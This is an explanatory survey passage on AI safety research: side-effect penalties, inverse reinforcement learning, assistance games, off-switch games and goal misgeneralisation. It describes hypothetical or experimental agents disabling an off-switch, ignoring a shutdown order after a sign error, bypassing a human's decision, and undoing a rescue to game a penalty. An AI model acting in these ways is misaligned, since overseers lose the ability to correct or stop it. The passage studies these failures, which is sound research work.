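*N* is the number of states, and reach(*s*, *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from *s* to *x* and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version also accounts for how long the agent takes.) The room has 11 squares, so there are 11 × 10 = 110 ways to place the robot and the box. From the start, the robot can reach 60 of them. It can reach only 10 with the box in the corner, and 47 with the box pushed right. The penalties are therefore 50/110 = 0.45 and 13/110 = 0.12. If the penalty is applied once, at the end, the safe route scores higher when λ exceeds about 6. At λ = 10, it scores 41.8 and the other route scores 40.5.

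In Krakovna and colleagues' tests on the box room, agents with this measure took the safe route, while agents with the simple penalty never did. But the researchers chose λ by trying eight values and keeping the one with the best hidden score, and an owner who could look up that score wouldn't need a penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra reward functions that it never has to pursue, and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

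penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) |.

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could still get from extra function *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent maximises its task reward minus λ × penalty/scale, where the scale is the sum of *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing) over all the extra functions. These functions can be random, because the method assumes that an action that ruins the owner's real goal, which nobody has written down, will also ruin many arbitrary goals. In the box room, five random functions were enough.

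Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. Suppose the owner is about to shut the agent down, and the agent can disable the off-switch. Disabling it makes every extra goal easier to pursue, so a measure that counts only losses gives no penalty, while attainable utility preservation gives a large one. Finishing the task can also incur a large penalty. In these tests, reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any extra goal. The penalty therefore equalled the scale, and the agent received 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished the task.

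### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline has caused more trouble than the choice of measure. The starting state, which seems a natural baseline, fails when something other than the agent changes the world. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer gets it, because eaten sushi counts as damage when compared with the starting state.

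An alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been had the agent done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi without the agent's involvement, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent earns 50 points for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and the agent loses points at every step. If it loses, say, 2 points a step with 15 steps left, it can avoid losing up to 30 points by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Agents in the experiments did put the vase back.

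Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline, in which the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It pays once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue. They compared the options in five small rooms, where a tick marks the best possible outcome:

| Agent | Box kept out of corner | Person not hit | Off-switch left alone | Vase stays rescued | Pallet not blocked |
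|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, starting state | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| Attainable utility, inaction | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, stepwise | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The agent in the last row had a perfect simulator of the room and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error, without a simulator, failed the off-switch test.

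The stepwise baseline has its own failures, as driving shows. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a robot driver would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since doing nothing would wreck the car anyway. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) remark in *SafeLife 1.0* that the robot might even conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive action.

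Other people make every baseline harder to apply. Suppose a visitor who enters a room knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the visitor from breaking the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the visitor wouldn't have. So it has to know what the visitor would have done on this particular visit, and knowing the average over possible visits isn't enough. A simulation can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but real events can't be replayed that way.

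With many agents, the comparison can fail even when every agent makes it perfectly. For example, a thousand delivery robots might cross a lawn that can survive a few crossings but not hundreds. Each robot compares the lawn with how it would look if that robot alone had stayed put. The other 999 would have killed the grass anyway, so no robot is penalized. Großmann makes a similar point, that rare failures can add up to a substantial risk when systems act at large scale.

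### The defence by future tasks

Why should an owner care about states that the agent can no longer reach? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, answer that she may want something else done later in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase today, it can't put flowers in it tomorrow. They therefore add a reward for being able to do a task drawn at random from all possible ones, where each task is to reach some particular state. In a world without chance events, the reward for future task *i* is

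γ^max(*n*ᵢ, *n*ᵢ′),

where γ is the discount factor, *n*ᵢ is the number of steps the task would take from the agent's present state, and *n*ᵢ′ the number it would take if the agent had done nothing so far. Taking the larger number means that the agent earns nothing by keeping open an option that would have closed without it. The paper proves that, in such a world, doing nothing earns at least as much of this extra reward as any other policy, so the agent has no reason to take the customer's sushi.

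This is a better foundation than the earlier penalties had, though in worlds without chance it creates the same incentives as relative reachability. It also returns to the baseline of doing nothing from the start. To explain why, the paper describes an agent that opens a door to go to the shop. Unless the agent closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. With a stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so there is no reward for closing the door. The older baseline rewards closing the door, but it also brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt.

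Undoing one's own effects can be good or bad, depending on what the task was for. Krakovna and colleagues would leave this to the task reward, for example by rewarding the agent for every state in which a vase is intact. That seems fair, since the agent's owner then has to describe only what she wants done, but she has to describe it correctly and as a lasting outcome.

If future tasks are drawn uniformly from all states, each irreversible change adds a smaller penalty than the one before. Take a kitchen with many breakable objects, and ignore how long tasks take. Breaking one object puts half of all combinations of whole and broken objects out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. The second adds 0.25, the third 0.125, and the tenth less than 0.001. An agent that breaks one egg for an omelette therefore incurs half of the largest possible penalty, and could then wreck the rest of the kitchen for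 no more than the other half. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) suggest giving more weight to the states that people value. This would help, but somebody would have to supply the weights, and much of the appeal of the approach was that nobody had to. Harm that leaves every option open, such as an hour of pain followed by full recovery, incurs almost no penalty under any of these measures.

### From dozens of states to billions

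Exact relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states. A room with 150 states has 22,500 pairs. The delivery robot's room with thirty breakable objects has 80 billion states and more than 6 × 10²¹ pairs. The future-task method has the same problem on a smaller scale. In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, the exact version cut the number of wrongly placed boxes from two to zero. With three of each, it ran out of memory, and a neural-network approximation still misplaced about one box per episode, compared with three when there was no penalty. Attainable utility preservation needs only one value function for each extra goal, so it had the best chance of scaling to larger environments.

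Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife, a game, to test such growth. Its levels are generated by a program and played on a 26 × 26 grid under the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, coloured green, earn no points and break easily. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

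Their own trial method penalized the agent for every cell that differed from the starting state. On a pattern-building task without random elements, raising the penalty weight λ from 0 to 2 reduced the damage score from 0.35 to 0.13, but task performance fell from 0.48 to 0.27. On a removal task with a source of random new yellow cells, even λ = 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91. The agent kept destroying new growth to restore the original board, which is the same failure as in the sushi problem, though nobody had designed this environment to show it.

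Attainable utility preservation did better in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020). The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the only extra reward function. On four tasks, side effects fell to 28%, 39%, 63% and about 75% of their level for an agent without a penalty. On the task with random growth (the 39% result), the agent also earned 11% more reward.

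These are real gains, but the agents still fall well short of leaving everything else alone. The researchers scored the agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. When λ was too large, the agent stopped moving. Using four or eight extra reward functions worked worse than using one, although the argument for the method gives reason to expect more to help. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) called the early results promising for some types of side effect but said that important challenges remained.

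### Do toy worlds isolate the problem or remove it?

Leike and colleagues defend small rooms as a minimal check because the learning problem is easy and there are few confounding factors, so an algorithm that misbehaves there is unlikely to be safe anywhere harder. Wainwright and Eckersley reply that safety problems are often difficult to foresee, and that a method tuned to a few hand-made rooms may achieve only "safety by overfitting". *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) adds that earlier work mostly used worlds small enough for a table of values, and that it is hard to define a side-effect measure general enough for many settings.

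SafeLife's results give the critics considerable support. The crude starting-state penalty, which looks hopeless in the sushi room, caused less damage than attainable utility preservation on two of the tasks without random growth. A small room also tests only for the failure its designer anticipated.

However, failures in the richer game are harder to interpret. Some of SafeLife's agents broke green patterns because they played badly, not because their reward encouraged it. The poor results with extra reward functions may likewise mean only that the networks learned those functions badly. Without the sushi and vase rooms, a bad score would have been hard to trace to the baseline. So failure in a toy world is strong evidence against a method, but success there is little evidence of how the method will scale. Leike and colleagues largely concede this, writing that their rooms leave out the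 problems that come with complexity.

### Penalties for language-model agents

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to agents built on language models. Several smaller models, the overseers, score each action that the main agent could take. The penalty is the sum of the differences between their scores for that action and their scores for a safe baseline action. Nobody has to guess λ, because it changes after every step:

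λ ← λ + η(loss − α).

Here α is the rate of violations the owner will accept, the loss is positive when a violation has just occurred, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The paper proves that the average loss ends up at or below α, whatever situations the agent meets, if the baseline action is always harmless and somebody observes the loss.

One test used MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventures with labels that mark ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played one game for 100 steps, ten times over, with five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5:

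| Setting | Avoidable violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target nearly halved the violations with no visible drawback, while the strictest eliminated most of what the agent gained by acting freely. In a second test, on code editing, weaker models kept a stronger model's rate of unsafe edits close to the target.

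The method achieves this partly by giving up the original aim of protecting things nobody thought to name. Turner's random goals were meant to protect those things, but here each overseer checked for one named concern: harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness or trust. The games also have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever action a model judged to involve the fewest violations. A long-run target also allows violations to continue indefinitely at the accepted rate, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

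## Can a machine learn what a person wants while helping them?

A reward function covers only what someone thought to write down, and penalties for side effects turned out to need their own lists. A machine could instead learn what its owner wants by watching her. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which produces behaviour from a given reward function.

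### What behaviour leaves open

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always has more than one member, and it always includes the function that gives zero reward for everything, because all policies are equally good under that function.

Suppose the owner of the delivery robot carries the parcel herself and walks around the vase. The way round earns 2 points, as before, and the way through earns 4 minus the vase's value to her. Her choice shows only that this value is at least 2 points, so it could be 2 or 2,000. Watching her in other rooms would narrow the range. If she accepts a detour of four extra moves in one room but breaks the vase to avoid six in another, it is worth between 4 and 6. Researchers have also added criteria for choosing among the reward functions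 that fit a person's behaviour. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as picking the function that makes the observed behaviour most likely.

All this assumes that she acts well, given what she wants. If she knocks over the vase, does she not care about it, or is she clumsy? Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The planner is whatever turns her wants into a policy π, including all her biases and slips, so that

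*p*(*R*) = π.

An observer sees only a person's policy π, which is how she acts in each situation. For every reward function *R*, some planner (a way of turning a reward function into a policy) produces exactly that policy. Without assumptions about the planner, her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function.

Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and find three very short explanations that fit any behaviour whatever:

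- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She gains a point for each action she actually takes, and always picks the action with the most immediate points.
- She loses a point for each action she actually takes, and always picks the worst action available.

These three explanations are never much longer than the best one. A program that correctly describes her values and biases can also compute her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the three. A worse rival puts a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function, which leaves the policy unchanged. It describes a person who wants the opposite of everything she really wants and fails to get any of it, and a preference for simplicity can't distinguish this explanation from the correct one.

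More data would not help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows the policy perfectly. The argument does have two weaknesses. Program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the true explanation could be a single character. It is also a conjecture, though a plausible one, that the true explanation is much longer than the degenerate ones. A true account of people's planning has to include facts such as that they pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security number, and that this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

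Inferring what a person wants from their behaviour requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as a mistake. People must share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's errors. A language model has been trained on many such judgements and might supply the assumptions. But speech is also behaviour, and using it as evidence about values assumes that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption seems reasonable, but behaviour alone cannot establish it.

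In practice, researchers usually assume that people choose well apart from random mistakes. This assumption does little harm in a simple task, such as carrying a parcel across a room. It does more harm as tasks get harder, because people then repeat the same mistakes, and a machine designed to account only for random mistakes will treat a repeated one as a preference.

### The assistance game

Watching has two other drawbacks. A robot that inferred its owner's desire for coffee and adopted it would want coffee for itself. And an owner who makes her coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, since she never shows where the spare beans are. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore made the person a player. Their game, now usually called an assistance game, consists of

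⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *R*}, *P*₀, γ⟩.

- *S* is the set of states, and *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions open to the human and the robot.
- *T* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. Only the human sees the actual one, θ.
- *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ) is a single reward that both players receive.
- *P*₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal, and both players know it.
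- γ is the discount factor.

A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total reward. The human's policy can depend on θ, while the robot's can depend only on the states and actions so far. The definition includes only one human, so a game with several principals would need a rule for weighing their goals.

Because the human and the robot share a reward, the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, with no separate reward needed for either. In the paper's example, the human makes two office supplies, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, a human working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She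 gives up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. In the best solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a grid with 500 random reward functions. An expert who went to the best square and stayed there taught the robot little beyond that square's location. The robot estimated the whole reward function better when the demonstrator visited several good areas.

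Both examples work only if the robot interprets the lesson correctly. The optimal pair of policies is the best the human and robot can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ, but nobody can program the human to follow her policy.

### Would the robot let itself be switched off?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether an agent that is uncertain about its goal still has the usual reason to keep people from switching it off. In the game, a robot is considering one action, worth *U* to the human. It can act at once and bypass her, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

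Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the robot can't tell which. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows the value, she will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her use the off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

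The incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of the next best option, here 6 − 2 = 4. For a human who always chooses correctly, Δ equals the smaller of the expected benefit from the good cases (6) and the expected harm from the bad ones (4). Neither amount can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible.

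Now let the human make the right call with probability *q*. Waiting is worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4,

which beats acting at once only if *q* is above 0.6. More generally, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability *p*, and *p* is at least a half, it should wait only if *q* is greater than *p*.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who is always right | Wait for a human who is right 90% of the time |
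|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

A human who is right nine times in ten has real influence over the first robot but none over the last. Even if the human is always right, the incentive to wait shrinks from 4 points to 0.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model of error, in which the human rarely gets important decisions wrong. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

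Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*).

Here π(*U*) is the probability that she allows the action, π′ is how fast that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her decision. The second is the loss her overruling would cause if it were independent of *U*. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks, and so does the first term. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds, in a different model, that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

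Sometimes anyone would want a machine to disobey. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, for example, should not let the toddler switch it off. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people err, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally.

A robot that defers to a person because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it becomes sure. A more capable learner reaches that point sooner, and after that the person is protected only if the robot's conclusions are accurate. Designers could deliberately keep the robot unsure, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss from adding more uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot had to choose from.

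### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli's robots performed worse when they had the wrong model of what the human cared about or how rational she was. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which such an error also removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown order.

A machine can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one worth 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. The two values of θ are equally likely, and only the human knows which is true. In one case in ten, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the machine count the −50 as +54. The machine then prefers the risky action for either value of θ, so learning about θ can't change its choice. If the human orders a shutdown halfway through, the machine continues, because its model assumes that people occasionally act at random and it can only interpret the order as a slip. The sign error and θ = 1 coincide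 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 points. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so they can't make up for this loss, and the human would be better off without the machine.

The earlier theorems don't cover this machine because they assume that it updates its beliefs correctly from a correct starting point. Carey's machine is uncertain only about θ, so it doesn't allow for the fault, which lies elsewhere. Hard-coding obedience to the shutdown order avoids the loss in this example, giving an expected value of 0.9, but the loss returns if the machine can take a route on which the order never reaches it. Carey prefers systems that obey as long as one small, verified module works, because a machine that is uncertain about everything that could matter would have far too much to compute.

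*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes a related complaint, that an assistance game essentially replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior, the list of possible reward functions and their probabilities. That is some progress, because the designer can leave the prior vague instead of committing to one reward function. But a want that is missing from Θ has probability zero, and no amount of evidence will raise it. The designer can therefore still leave out something the person wants, as could happen when specifying a reward function directly.

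### When the machine knows more than the person

A correct model and a perfectly rational human are still not enough if the machine has seen things that she hasn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a person wants an assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

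| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the human's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected payoff is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The two can raise it to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. This is the only optimal solution, and in it the assistant bypasses the human half the time.

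Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer, and that a person who knows everything the assistant knows can safely keep the decision for herself. When each knows something the other doesn't, telling the person more, or the assistant less, sometimes backfires and makes the assistant defer less often. This problem goes away if the assistant can report everything it has seen, because the person can then decide. With a very capable system, though, a complete report may be more than anyone could read.

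In this example, the assistant skips the question for the person's own good. But she can't tell whether it did so because it knows better or because its goal is wrong.

### Why exact solutions are out of reach

The off-switch game has one decision and is simple enough to solve by hand. In longer games where two players hold different information, the time needed to find their best joint plan can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that assistance games are easier than that, because θ is the only information the players don't share. The game reduces to a single-agent problem with |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states, in which an imaginary coordinator instructs both players. The robot then needs to remember only the current state and its belief about θ.

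Even this smaller problem is hard. A belief assigns a probability to every goal, so there are infinitely many beliefs to plan for. At each step the coordinator must also choose a rule that sets the human's action for each possible goal. With five actions and 20 goals, there are 5²⁰ such rules, about 10¹⁴. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described the games as previously intractable and presented a more efficient version of the backwards value calculation, which solved the delivery robot's room. Experiments still used only small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals.

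### AssistanceZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human and an assistant build a house together in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks with over 20,000 possible actions. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point when either makes a mistake.

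The researchers first fixed a model of the human, a program that builds roughly as people do, and searched for the best assistant for it. This removes the human's half of the planning problem. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), mostly failed. PPO adjusts a policy towards whatever has earned more reward, but an assistant that doesn't yet know the blueprint usually places blocks wrongly. The clearest early signal is therefore that building loses points, and the assistant learned to build almost nothing. The human's own successes and failures count towards the same reward, which added noise.

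AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which type of block belongs at each location and what the human will do next. A search procedure, adapted from the program AlphaZero that mastered Go and chess, uses those predictions to try out sequences of moves. The researchers tested the assistants on 1,000 episodes with houses that had not appeared in training:

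| Assistant | Human's building actions | House completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| PPO, basic version | 203 | 71.6% | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |

The trained network did equally well without search at test time, so its advantage came from training and not from extra computation during use. The best PPO version was also helped by a reward that counted only its own blocks. An assistant with that reward could gain by keeping the human from building, and the researchers call the reward potentially dangerous.

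The assistant's performance depended heavily on the human model used in training. Models that built to maximise reward predicted real players badly and worked too fast, finishing nearly the whole house in ten minutes, when people had finished 80%. Assistants trained with these models did worst. The best model to train with combined search with imitation of human play, recorded in only 18 sessions with five people. Assuming that people plan well thus produced worse help, which is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

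Sixteen people then played with the resulting assistant. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with an assistant trained to imitate the expert, in varying order. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for the expert and 1.7 for the imitator. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed the others of the same kind.

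The study was small, with sixteen players and a single expert, and the researchers did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they thought would be hard to apply to this game. Still, the study shows that assistance games can work with more than a handful of goals.

### What the assistant already had

All 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals were arrangements of ten types of block on a known grid, and the assistant had trained on houses from the same collection. It could misjudge details such as the roof, but the player always wanted a house.

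Given the goal, the reward could be calculated by counting blocks. During training, the computer had the blueprint and could score every move exactly, and the network learned to predict goals by comparing its predictions with the right answers. No such answers exist for most of what people want from an assistant.

The model of the human was also trained with known goals, on data showing what people did after the researchers told them what to build. Because the goals were shown on the screen, the researchers did not face Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating what people want from the mistakes they make. The players also didn't have to work out what they wanted, whereas *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* points out that users are often not very aware of their own preferences.

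Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a way to apply the method to language models. Messages would serve as actions and written task descriptions as goals. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions before answering, and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user. But the judge would be a learned proxy and, like any other, would have errors that strong optimisation can exploit. The proposal looks safest for programming, where hidden tests can partly replace the judge.

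### Two guarantees from 2026

AssistanceZero has experimental results but no proof that it will perform well. Two papers from July 2026 each prove that an assistant will do well in a restricted kind of game.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game of *T* rounds. In each round, the human has a preference that only she sees and takes an action. The assistant responds to her action, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The paper compares their total reward with what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 30 billion, so checking them all is impractical.

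The algorithms avoid this by exploiting diminishing returns. An assistant's policy is a list of responses, one for each thing the human might do. Adding a good response helps less when the list already has many, because it helps only with preferences the others serve badly. For such problems, fast methods can guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/*e* of the best possible value, about 63%. Over *T* rounds, the total shortfall from that level grows no faster than about *T*^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. Halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players start with a shared code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies, the total shortfall grows only as √*T*, and halving the average takes four times as many rounds, though agreeing on the code takes extra work. No efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63% unless RP = NP, which would contradict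 a standard belief about which problems computers can solve quickly.

The sets of possible preferences and actions must be finite, and the human must follow her part of the algorithm. Her preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. The paper proves that learning has fundamental limits without this condition, which a recommender system that shapes its users' tastes would violate. The assistant must also see the true reward after every round, which is a strong assumption because usually nobody can measure how much the person actually benefited.

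Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, ask when a single action can completely reveal the goal. In their example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the human goes first. A block can go on top or at the side. Shape A needs two blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

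A robot that uses ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the human ignores it. Someone who wants A will then always place her block at the side, while someone who wants B will do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for A is *b*, its belief in A after seeing a block at the side is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

When *b* is below 1/3, this stays below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes B. If the human starts with a block on top, the robot puts one at the side, which also completes B. She can't get shape A whatever she does, however rational the robot believes her to be.

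The robot can fix this by assuming that the human is teaching. Someone who wants B would do better to start on top, because that leaves no doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean A, and the robot becomes certain after one move, from any prior strictly between 0 and 1. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution to the whole game, with computation that grows only with the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. They call the robot corrigible because the human can always steer it to the shape she wants, but the result does not address whether it would accept being switched off.

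The theorem applies only if each goal has its own signalling action and the human gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip maker gives up 0.02 to show that she is nearly indifferent, so the theorem doesn't cover her game. The proof also takes the limit in which the human is fully rational and anticipates the robot's reasoning. Suppose a real person wants shape B and pays no attention to the robot. Half the time she will start at the side, and the robot will confidently build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot at least responds to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. A user could learn the code after seeing the wrong shape once or twice, as long as wrong shapes do little harm.

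The method also needs a separate action to signal each goal, so it can't scale to more goals than there are actions. The Minecraft game has about 20,000 actions and 10⁴⁰⁰ goals.

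## Do learned values carry over to situations that training never covered?

The Minecraft assistant built houses it had never seen, but they came from the same collection as the houses in its training. A widely used assistant will meet situations unlike anything in its training. Its good behaviour might not carry over to them, for three reasons. Several goals may fit the training, and the assistant may learn the wrong one. It may begin to describe the world in new terms, in which its old goal has no clear meaning. Its skills may also carry over without its values.

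### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new setting, by an agent whose behaviour in training looked right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The game generates its levels automatically, so the agent couldn't memorise a route and had to learn to play well. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

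This differs from reward hacking because the reward function was correct throughout, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels. Collecting the coin and going right earned the same points in every training level, so the points couldn't determine which of the two the agent would learn.

Each level also ends at a wall, so the agent may have been heading for that. To test this, the researchers built levels with a wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But its critic, the part that estimates how many points are still to come, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The part of the agent that chooses actions had learned to go right instead of seeking the coin, while the critic had learned to value the wall.

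Calling this a wrong goal requires some test of whether the agent has a goal at all. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. Either the agent was pursuing some reward function *R*, or it was a "device" following a fixed rule *d* that serves no goal:

P(τ | agent) = Σ P(*R*) P(τ | *R*), summed over reward functions

P(τ | device) = Σ P(*d*) P(τ | *d*), summed over rules

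Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new setting but its behaviour there is, on average, more likely to be goal-directed than not. In a small grid world, this test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 7% to an agent that had memorised a route and got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

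More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the cheese always lay near the top right corner, Langosco's agent kept relying on the corner until the cheese was spread over quite a large region. The amount of variety needed in one game therefore doesn't reliably predict the amount needed in another.

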